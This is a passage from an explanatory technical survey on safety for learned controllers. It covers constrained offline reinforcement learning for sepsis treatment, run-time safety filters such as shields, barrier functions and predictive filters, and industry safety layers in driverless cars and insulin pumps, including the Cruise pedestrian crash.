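One objection to guardians is that they preserve bad habits. If most clinicians give too much fluid, excessive fluid counts as familiar, and CORMPO's approach would even give it a bonus. The concern is realistic because *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* lists datasets dominated by suboptimal examples among the challenges of learning from medical records.

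A guardian can still let the policy depart from what most clinicians do. OGSRL's region includes every treatment that is common enough, so the policy can choose the best of them. For example, the OVISS rule would have started vasopressin far more often than clinicians did, and a guardian would probably allow much of that increase because many patients had already received the drug. This flexibility helps when clinicians disagree, as they do about vasopressin. But if nearly all of them make the same mistake, the better treatment is outside the region. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of new treatments.

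The second response is to set explicit medical limits, but these cover only the harms their designers thought of. OGSRL limits low oxygen and low urine output, but not total fluid. A policy might meet the urine output limit by giving so much fluid that it overloads the patient's lungs.

Another option is to estimate harm directly. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) builds on the idea of medical dead-ends. Its system issues warnings when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs based on their estimated values. This can flag a common treatment as dangerous, which a guardian cannot do, but it reintroduces confounding by severity. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them.

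### Patients who resemble nobody in the records

The other main objection is that the guardian may give no guidance on treating patients with rare conditions. If a patient's state is unfamiliar, every treatment may fall outside the support, so OGSRL's cost is 1 whichever treatment the policy chooses. That cost still counts towards the overall limit.

Suppose 2% of patients remain outside the support for all 18 steps of their treatment. Ignoring discounting, they alone bring the average to 0.36 steps outside the support per patient, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.05. The designers could remove these patients from the training data, but the policy would then be untrained for them. They could instead raise the limit to 0.4, but if a better treatment brought these patients back into the support, the policy could give other patients unfamiliar treatments and still meet the limit.

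In CORMPO, the density adjustment pulls an unusual patient's treatment towards that of the nearest common patients. The density estimate uses the 100 nearest samples, but the training data contain only about 50 samples per patient on average. Even if one earlier patient had exactly the same rare condition, about half of the neighbours would usually come from patients without it. Tumay and colleagues also set a high threshold on patient data, the 35th percentile, so roughly a third of the recorded situations they used to set it count as too unfamiliar.

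Fixed medical limits can be wrong for the same patients. Doctors often aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92% in people whose chronic lung disease makes extra oxygen dangerous, so a minimum of 92% would encourage giving them too much oxygen. Patients with kidney failure may produce almost no urine whatever the treatment. OGSRL's reward also gives little weight to improvement in very sick patients, because reducing a SOFA score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while reducing it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01.

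Removing the guardian would not give the policy more data on patients who are rare in the records. The policy would still learn from the same few examples and might extrapolate from them with unjustified confidence. Records from more hospitals would help, particularly for OGSRL, which used data from a single hospital system. Researchers could also report how many patients in each group fall outside the support and how the policy performs for them.

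A guardian could also leave decisions about unfamiliar patients to a clinician, but one that operates only during training cannot do this when the patient arrives. The more recent *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines constraint-aware training with a safety filter that operates while the policy is in use.

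## Safety filters that correct actions at run time

A safety filter, unlike a guardian, works while the policy is in use. It sits between the policy and the brakes, steering or drug pump, and passes, modifies or replaces each action the policy proposes.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the parts that such filters share. A *monitor* checks whether the proposed action is safe, and an *intervention* scheme changes the action if it isn't. Both rely on a *fallback*, a way of acting that would keep the system out of the failure set from then on. The monitor therefore checks whether the system could still avoid failure after the action, and not only whether the next state is a failure. This means checking that the system would stay outside the backward reachable tube.

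A *safe set* is a set of states from which the system can still be kept safe. A perfect filter would override only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a policy behind such a filter can still reach the best performance that safety allows, so engineers can design the filter without knowing what task the policy performs. For most real machines, a perfect filter is too hard to compute, so engineers use one of four approximate designs.

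### Shields from logical rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a set of rules and a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The rules are written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.

In one example, a shield restricts the controller of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. According to the model, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the inflow and outflow are always the worst the model allows for the controller. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, and the shield permits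 only actions that are certain to lead to such a state.

The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Six litres could flow in before the valve may close again, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy chooses and replace it if it isn't permitted. The second version works with a policy that is already trained, but if the policy trained with the shield, the shield has to stay on after training.

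Rules about red lights, lanes and speed limits fit this design well, but its guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. For example, if water can flow in at 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres lets the tank overflow. The method also needs a finite number of states (the tank required 602), so designers have to divide quantities such as speed and distance into steps.

### Switching to a trusted backup

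The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simpler backup controller that they trust. A decision module uses the current state and the first controller's proposed action to determine whether the backup could still take over safely. If it could, the module passes the proposed action. Otherwise, it uses the backup's action.

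*Model predictive shielding* makes this decision by simulation. At each update, it predicts what would happen if the car carried out the proposed action until the next update and then switched to the backup. If the car would reach a state in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, such as standing still, the filter passes the action. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it will work.

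Suppose a car is 50 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has full braking as its backup. The policy proposes holding the speed, and the filter checks every tenth of a second. The car would travel 2 metres before the next check and need another 40 to stop, so the filter passes the action. It keeps passing it until the lorry is less than 42 metres away, then brakes at full force. This is safe if the model is right, but abrupt. Switching filters can also alternate rapidly between the policy and the backup when the policy repeatedly proposes actions that bring the car towards the limit.

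### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* can make the intervention more gradual. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Here γ sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

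For a car d metres from a stationary obstacle at speed v, with maximum braking b, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. This gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}$$

With γ at 1 per second, the condition becomes −v − va/b ≥ −h. Solving for a gives the highest permitted acceleration:

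$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 50 metres, 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s², h is 50 − 40 = 10 metres, and the limit is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the policy proposes 0, the filter changes it to −2.5. If the policy proposes −3, which is harder braking than necessary, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For a car holding 20 m/s, this filter starts to intervene 60 metres from the lorry, compared with 42 metres for the switching filter. The designer can adjust this distance through γ. With γ at 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit in the example would be −3.75 m/s². With γ at 2 per second, it would be 0, so the filter would not yet intervene.

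With more than one control, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the action u closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition:

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

For many vehicles this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The inputs are the state x, the proposed action, the equations of motion and h. The output is the corrected action.

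Finding h is the hard part. The distance d alone would not work because its rate of change is −v whatever the acceleration, so the filter could not satisfy the condition by changing the acceleration. The function above works because the limit at h = 0 is a = −b, the hardest braking the car can achieve. For complicated machines, Hsu and colleagues call the search for valid barrier functions an open research problem.

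### Predictive filters

A *predictive filter* does not need a fixed backup controller. At every step, it searches for a plan of H actions by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_k \notin F \;\text{ for } k<H, \quad x_H \in \Omega$$

Here x_k is the predicted state after k steps, F is the failure set, and Ω is a small set of states already known to be safe. The filter takes as inputs the current state, the proposed action, a model of the system and Ω. It outputs the first action of the plan and keeps the rest as a fallback. If the search fails at the next step, the filter carries out what remains of the last successful plan. Engineers enlarge F and shrink Ω to allow for errors in the model, so that the car stays safe even if it strays somewhat from the plan.

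Such a plan can steer around the lorry when the next lane is free, whereas a filter whose only backup is braking has to stop. However, planning this way requires more computation at every step.

A safety filter that only prevents failure can let a car weave within its lane indefinitely. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability conditions to the filter and demonstrates them in a driver-assistance scenario where the car must settle onto a reference path.

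### Where the safe set comes from

*Reachability analysis* calculates the largest safe set from the failure set and the equations of motion. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, with negative values inside it. The Hamilton-Jacobi method works backwards in time:

$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \right\}$$

The function f gives the next state, u is the controller's action, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. V is the smallest distance to failure under the best control actions and the worst possible disturbance. After enough steps, V stops changing. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set, and the others form the backward reachable tube.

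For a car that can only brake for a stationary lorry, the condition h ≥ 0 already describes this set. For more complicated systems, V can serve as a barrier function where it is smooth enough. A backup or predictive plan can also end in V's safe set. Solving the game behind a logical shield is a similar calculation over a finite set of states.

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A six-variable grid as fine as the three-variable grid Qadri and colleagues used would need 64 trillion points. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the resulting filter no longer has a firm guarantee.

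### What the guarantee assumes

A filter's guarantee holds only within its *operational design domain*, the conditions engineers designed it for. In the barrier example, the margin h is 10 metres, and several ordinary errors can use it up.

The filter needs an accurate estimate of how well the car brakes. On the wet road described earlier, the car takes 80 metres to stop, so a collision is already inevitable at a distance of 50 metres. A filter set for a dry road would still calculate a margin of 10 metres.

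Sensing errors and delays matter just as much. If the sensors place the lorry 10 metres too far away, the true margin is zero. A half-second delay between measurement and braking has the same effect, because the car travels 10 metres in that time. Engineers can subtract known errors and delays from h in advance. Allowing for a sensing error of 3 metres and a delay of 0.3 seconds would reduce h from 10 metres to 1, and the filter would brake almost fully.

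Other road users are harder to allow for. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of this car, h jumps to −10, and no filter can prevent an impact by braking. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in the safe set and its surroundings behave as the model allows. If the designer assumes that anyone might do anything, the filter hardly lets the car move. Assuming reasonable behaviour makes the car usable, but the guarantee then fails to hold when someone behaves unreasonably.

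Treatment is harder to filter than driving. A dose ceiling is a simple medical filter that needs no predictions, but it does not check whether a permitted dose leaves the patient in a recoverable state. The designs above do check this, but they need a fallback. A car can usually fall back on stopping, whereas stopping a vasopressor may cause the patient's blood pressure to collapse. A barrier function for blood pressure would also need an estimate of how much the next dose will raise it. This effect varies between patients, and estimates learned from charts can be confounded by severity of illness.

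Some care settings use run-time checks without a formal guarantee. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a second model that checks the replies of a conversational AI system, for instance during autism therapy at home. The second model can block a reply, have the system write another or redirect the conversation. They say the check has no formal guarantee because estimates of the situation are uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

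### When the filter and the planner share a blind spot

A filter can calculate correctly and still fail because its information about the road is wrong. Suppose one neural network processes the camera images for both the policy and the filter, and it misses the lorry. The policy proposes to hold the speed. The nearest obstacle in the filter's input is 300 metres away, so h is 260 metres instead of 10, and the filter passes the action.

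A safety filter can depend on learned perception. *SEO* (2023), a framework for neural driving controllers, describes a filter that corrects steering using the distance and angle to an obstacle, both estimated by perception models. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace how a perception error spreads. A robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it. By the time the robot could react, it is too late to stop. They also warn that components that share representations and training data can fail together.

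Giving the filter its own sensors helps to the extent that their errors are independent of the planner's. If the planner's cameras miss one lorry in 10,000 and the filter's radar independently misses one in 1,000, both miss one in 10 million. If the filter uses the planner's cameras instead, the rate is one in 10,000, the same as without a filter. Real sensors fall in between, since heavy rain can degrade several at once.

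*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a shield that lets a robot carry out only actions that pass its check, however bad the learned components are. The paper excludes sensor blind spots and loads missing from the robot's model from any guarantee.

### The cost of needless interventions

Engineers have to measure how much useful behaviour a safety filter prevents, because a filter could prevent every crash by keeping the car parked. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and took the off-ramp instead.

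*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding, a barrier function based on a simulated backup manoeuvre, and a method called gatekeeper. It compares each filter's *filter-inactive set*, the states in which the filter leaves the policy's action alone, and the share of time in simulations for which the filter kept the original controller's action.

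Gatekeeper uses the same check as model predictive shielding but tests many switching times. It allows the action if the original controller could safely continue for some period, up to a set limit, before the backup takes over. It therefore accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and often more.

In one test, a robot had to get through a corridor that a fast obstacle repeatedly swept, and the robot could take refuge in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove in a clear motorway lane, and its backup plan was to move to an empty lane on the far side of a neighbouring vehicle. The results are averages over five trials.

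| Filter | Controller kept, corridor | Goal reached, corridor | Controller kept, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with backup | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. On the motorway, they made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because they require the backup manoeuvre to be available almost immediately. Gatekeeper never intervened on the motorway and the car still drove safely, so the other filters' interventions were unnecessary.

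Gatekeeper's advantage depends on longer predictions. On the motorway it could approve six seconds of driving followed by a three-second lane change. On a real road, that would require predicting the neighbouring vehicle's motion correctly for nine seconds. A poor choice of backup also shrinks the set of states from which the car can recover, so the filter intervenes more often.

The share of time a filter keeps the original action does not distinguish needless interventions from necessary ones. Researchers can distinguish them in a simulator by letting the overridden policy continue from the same state and checking whether a crash follows. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting how often a robot resorts to its fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

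### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

All of these designs need a known failure set, but some failures, such as tailgating, have no exact definition. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses demonstrations instead. It builds on Qadri and colleagues' result that inverse constraint learning ideally recovers the backward reachable tube, and therefore also the safe set outside it.

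The method requires the equations of motion and a *reference controller*, which pursues the task without regard to safety. The reference controller takes the place of the known reward in other inverse methods. Most of the experiments used this version:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation. Whenever its action would break the current constraint, replace it with the closest action on a grid that would not.
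2. Train a constraint network to distinguish the states in these runs from the experts' states. Repeat both steps until the constraint settles.
3. Run the reference controller without a filter, and label each state as unsafe if the constraint network's output reaches a threshold δ.
4. Train a second network as the barrier function. It should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it should satisfy the barrier condition along safe stretches.

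Yang and Sibai tested the resulting filter on four simulated tasks. The table compares it with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier network trained on correct safety labels. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that reached the goal.

| Task | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing a round obstacle | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
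| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

In the first row, ROCBF had no collisions but rarely let the robot reach its goal, so collision rates alone are not enough to judge a filter. ROCBF relies on where the demonstrations lie, much like a model of data support, while Yang and Sibai's method also uses what the reference controller would have done.

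The paper describes its results as comparable to training on correct labels. That is fair for the first three tasks, but the quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often as it did with correct labels. A version that retrains the barrier function in every round and uses it to correct the actions reduced the quadrotor's crash rate to 9.3% but took about 25% longer to train.

The demonstrations were also easier to learn from than human driving would be, because the "experts" were the same reference controllers with a barrier-function filter and departed from the reference only for safety. Human drivers also depart from it for comfort or out of habit, which would make the learned safe set too small. Performance is also highly sensitive to the threshold δ. Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6 and suggest choosing the best one on validation data. But counting failures in validation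 runs requires a definition of failure, which the demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Adjusting caution to the policy's confidence

A filter with a fixed γ is equally strict on roads the policy handles well and on roads it has never seen. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) make γ depend on how familiar the situation is. Like Rezaee and Yadmellat, they detect unfamiliar situations with a network that reconstructs its input, here an autoencoder trained on the policy's observations. A larger reconstruction error lowers the confidence and makes the filter stricter.

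The tests used a simulated F1TENTH racing car, a small research vehicle. The policy was trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and then had to drive on three tracks with sharp corners in both directions. The barrier function was the car's clearance from the track boundary during the best of three emergency stops. This clearance could shrink by at most 8% per step at the lowest confidence (γ = 0.08) and at most 55% per step at full confidence (γ = 0.55).

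Each method drove 60 laps with the grip the filter assumed and 60 with much less, which put the car outside the filter's operational design domain.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

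The adjustable filter was about as fast as the permissive one when grip was as expected. When grip was low, the adjustable and strict filters both avoided all crashes, but the adjustable one was half a second faster per lap.

Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary and want broader tests, including on real robots. The gain over the strict filter was small, at 4% of the lap time with normal grip and less than 2% with low grip. The autoencoder cannot detect grip. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and these happened to be the places where low grip was most dangerous. On an icy corner that the policy had driven thousands of times, confidence could stay high, and the filter would be at its most permissive even though the car needed a large safety margin.

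## Safety layers in road vehicles and medical devices

Developers of driverless cars and insulin pumps already put safety filters between a controller and the machine. They usually describe what the filter is designed to do, but rarely publish how often it intervenes or what it misses. The evidence is better for insulin pumps than for cars, because researchers have tested pumps in randomised trials.

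### A following distance with stated assumptions

*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) acknowledge in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent other cars from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure only that the car never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits.

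The best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably can, while the rear car goes on accelerating until it has had time to respond:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or more, and the front car brakes at b_max or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

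Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 5 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then about 55 metres. If the front car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², 21 metres is enough. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 111 metres.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may take up to ρ to respond. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

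The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and the rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake. A high b_max covers more cases but requires gaps so long that the car obstructs traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, and suggest different ones for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. Unlike a distance inferred from recorded drivers, the formula makes the assumptions behind a following distance explicit. It also takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given, so the sensors need a separate guarantee.

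### Correcting a human driver

Toyota's Guardian concept, presented in January 2019, applies a safety filter to a human driver's actions. The driver controls the car except when the system anticipates a crash and corrects the steering, braking or acceleration. Guardian acts while the car is being driven, unlike the guardian models that restrict a treatment policy during training.

Toyota wanted Guardian to blend human and machine control instead of switching between them. The company compares this to a fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a computer turns the pilot's intention into movements that keep the aircraft stable. It admits that this is much harder in a car. A jet's safe limits depend mainly on how the aircraft flies, while a car's also depend on detecting everything around it and predicting what those things will do.

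A filter for a human driver also has to estimate what the driver has noticed. MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* describes trials on private test grounds in which cameras inside the car tracked the driver's head and gaze while radar and other sensors monitored the traffic. One of the first tests was a left turn across oncoming vehicles. If the driver has seen an approaching car and is waiting for it to pass, a correction is unnecessary and may be distracting.

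The main evidence in Toyota's announcement is a reconstruction of one crash. A manually driven test vehicle had recorded a three-car collision on a Californian motorway. Toyota recreated the scene in simulation and on a test track, and concluded that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the other cars. This shows that a correction existed, but the engineers already knew how the crash unfolded and had time to look for one. It does not show how often the system would intervene wrongly.

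At the time, Gardner Business Media reported that Guardian was unlikely to be available before the early 2020s. Toyota also intended it as a backup for self-driving systems, including other companies' systems.

### SafetyNet

A Toyota subsidiary tested a related idea on a learned driving policy. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of human driving and put a rule-based fallback layer behind it. The layer makes three checks on every planned path:

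1. Can the car physically follow the path, within limits on acceleration, turning and sudden changes in either?
2. Does the path obey the law? It must not run a red light or stop sign, take another driver's right of way or leave the road.
3. Does the path come too close to where other road users are likely to be?

If the path passes the checks, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates simple alternatives, such as holding the speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these and picks the acceptable one closest to the planner's path.

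The researchers compared the planner with and without the safety layer in a simulator based on recorded traffic, in which other road users could brake for the car but not steer around it.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

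The layer prevented 95% of the collisions. It caught the planner cutting corners and treating buses as car-sized. Some failures to give way arose because the researchers had shifted the car's position during training to teach the planner to recover from errors. Adding the layer reduced collisions sharply, even with little training data, whereas adding more data reduced them only slowly.

Vitelli and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the layer makes it safe to deploy even immature planners. With the layer, there were still 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or about one every 217 miles, although the count includes any approach within five centimetres of an obstacle or road edge. In one of these failures, the car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about staying clear of the line, and it did not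 allow fully for errors in its predictions.

The simulator could also fail to detect collisions caused by perception errors. Its scenes came from the output of the car's perception system, so a pedestrian the system had missed would be absent from the simulation too. The planner could drive through that spot without the test counting a collision.

The team then drove the system for just over 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, 150 miles would produce about 0.7 collisions on average, so a run with no collisions would be about as likely as not. The test showed that the system could handle real streets, but it was far too short to measure safety.

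### What Waymo and NVIDIA claim

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a separate onboard system checks every path its learned planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system is itself partly learned. Waymo calls it "independent" and a "hard backstop".

Waymo justifies the safety layer by arguing that learned models make unpredictable mistakes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best AI models hallucinate. He sees a risk in relying on a single *end-to-end* system, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

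How independent the layer is from the planner remains unclear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, generates paths for the car and signals for validating them. It also says that the model's explicit list of objects and road features makes validation possible. Smaller versions of the model run in the car. If the validation layer relies on that list, both it and the planner could miss a lorry that the list omits. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, but neither post says whether the layer processes any of these separately.

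Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to find bad driving in simulations and on the road. Waymo says that without it, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic comes from the same foundation model as the driving system, so the two could share some errors.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That result reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or approves a bad one. Fleet mileage is also a slow way to prove very high safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a fatality rate one-thousandth that of human drivers would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which engineers would have to repeat after each change to the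 planning software.

NVIDIA supplies computers and driving software to carmakers. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it combines an end-to-end driving model with a parallel "classical safety stack", which adds backup functions and limits. This is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible for supervising it. For driverless taxis, NVIDIA offers Halos, a safety platform whose rule-based functions include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. NVIDIA also promises "independent safety checks" on its Alpamayo driving model in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

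Engineers add rules partly because end-to-end models are hard to verify. They traditionally test each part of a system and then reason about the combination. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, says this is impossible with end-to-end systems. A rule-based braking function is small enough to test separately, even if the model it supervises is not.

NVIDIA also points out that the operating system underneath Halos is certified to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for *functional safety*, which covers hardware faults and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish this from *nominal safety*, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed. A car with certified electronics can still pull out in front of a lorry. NVIDIA's inspection lab also covers ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise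 without any fault, and checks that partners' systems meet the relevant rules. The lab has outside accreditation, but NVIDIA owns it and also supplies the platform the partners use.

Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European self-driving taxi, van and lorry projects he describes is running as a full commercial service on public roads, and that most still need regulatory approval.

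Outside researchers can say little about such layers. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them, and they list safety assurance during driving among the field's open problems.

### A fallback that injured a pedestrian

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback can do harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her. As a fallback, it then tried to pull over while she was underneath it.

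California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the taxi had moved about 20 feet at 7 mph with the woman pinned under it. The department said this had probably made her injuries worse (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

In recall documents published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise explained how its taxis' software chose what to do after a collision. In many cases the taxi pulled out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was, depending on who or what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to the recall notice, the software could pull the taxi over when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

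Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here it was the wrong response, and the software needed to detect the person under the car to choose correctly. A filter that checked only whether the path to the kerb was clear of other traffic could have approved the manoeuvre.

RSS would not have resolved this case either, because the human driver caused the first collision and a rule about following distance does not cover a person already under the wheels.

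Cruise stopped its driverless service on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. Krisher (2023) reported that the updated cars would stay stopped in similar cases. NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise cars behaved near pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

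### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin raises glucose and can eventually cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much can lower glucose until the person loses consciousness. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump.

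The pump's main safety function is *predicted-low suspension*. Suppose glucose is a normal 120 mg/dL but is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line forecast gives 60 mg/dL in half an hour, below the usual danger threshold of 70, so the pump stops delivering insulin now. It has to act early because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, much as a car keeps moving after the driver brakes.

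Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. It reduces the background flow of insulin when it predicts a drop towards the low end of the normal range, and stops the flow when it predicts a value below 70. If it predicts a value above 180, it can give an extra dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount and at most once an hour. These limits leave time for one dose to take effect before the next. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to a background rate that the patient and clinician programmed in advance.

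Forlenza and colleagues measured the effect of suspension alone in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia* (2018). In a crossover trial, 103 people used a pump for three weeks with suspension and three weeks without it. The median time spent below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with suspension (about 37 minutes a day) and 3.2% without it (about 46 minutes). Average glucose was similar in both periods, so suspension reduced low glucose without generally raising glucose levels.

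Brown and colleagues tested the complete Control-IQ system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 people to the system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. Time below 70 mg/dL fell slightly more with Control-IQ.

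Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed. The suspension rule could not have prevented this, because it protects against too much insulin and the patient was getting too little.

### What the FDA requires

In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ as the first *interoperable automated glycemic controller*. This is software that can work with compatible sensors and pumps, including those from different manufacturers. The rules for the category require a developer to:

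- provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and the situations in which they will use the device
- show in a study of users that patients can operate it safely
- specify how accurate a connected sensor must be and how reliably a connected pump must deliver insulin
- demonstrate that treatment stays safe when the connection between devices is interrupted, lost or restored
- agree with the makers of the connected devices on who investigates complaints and reports injuries

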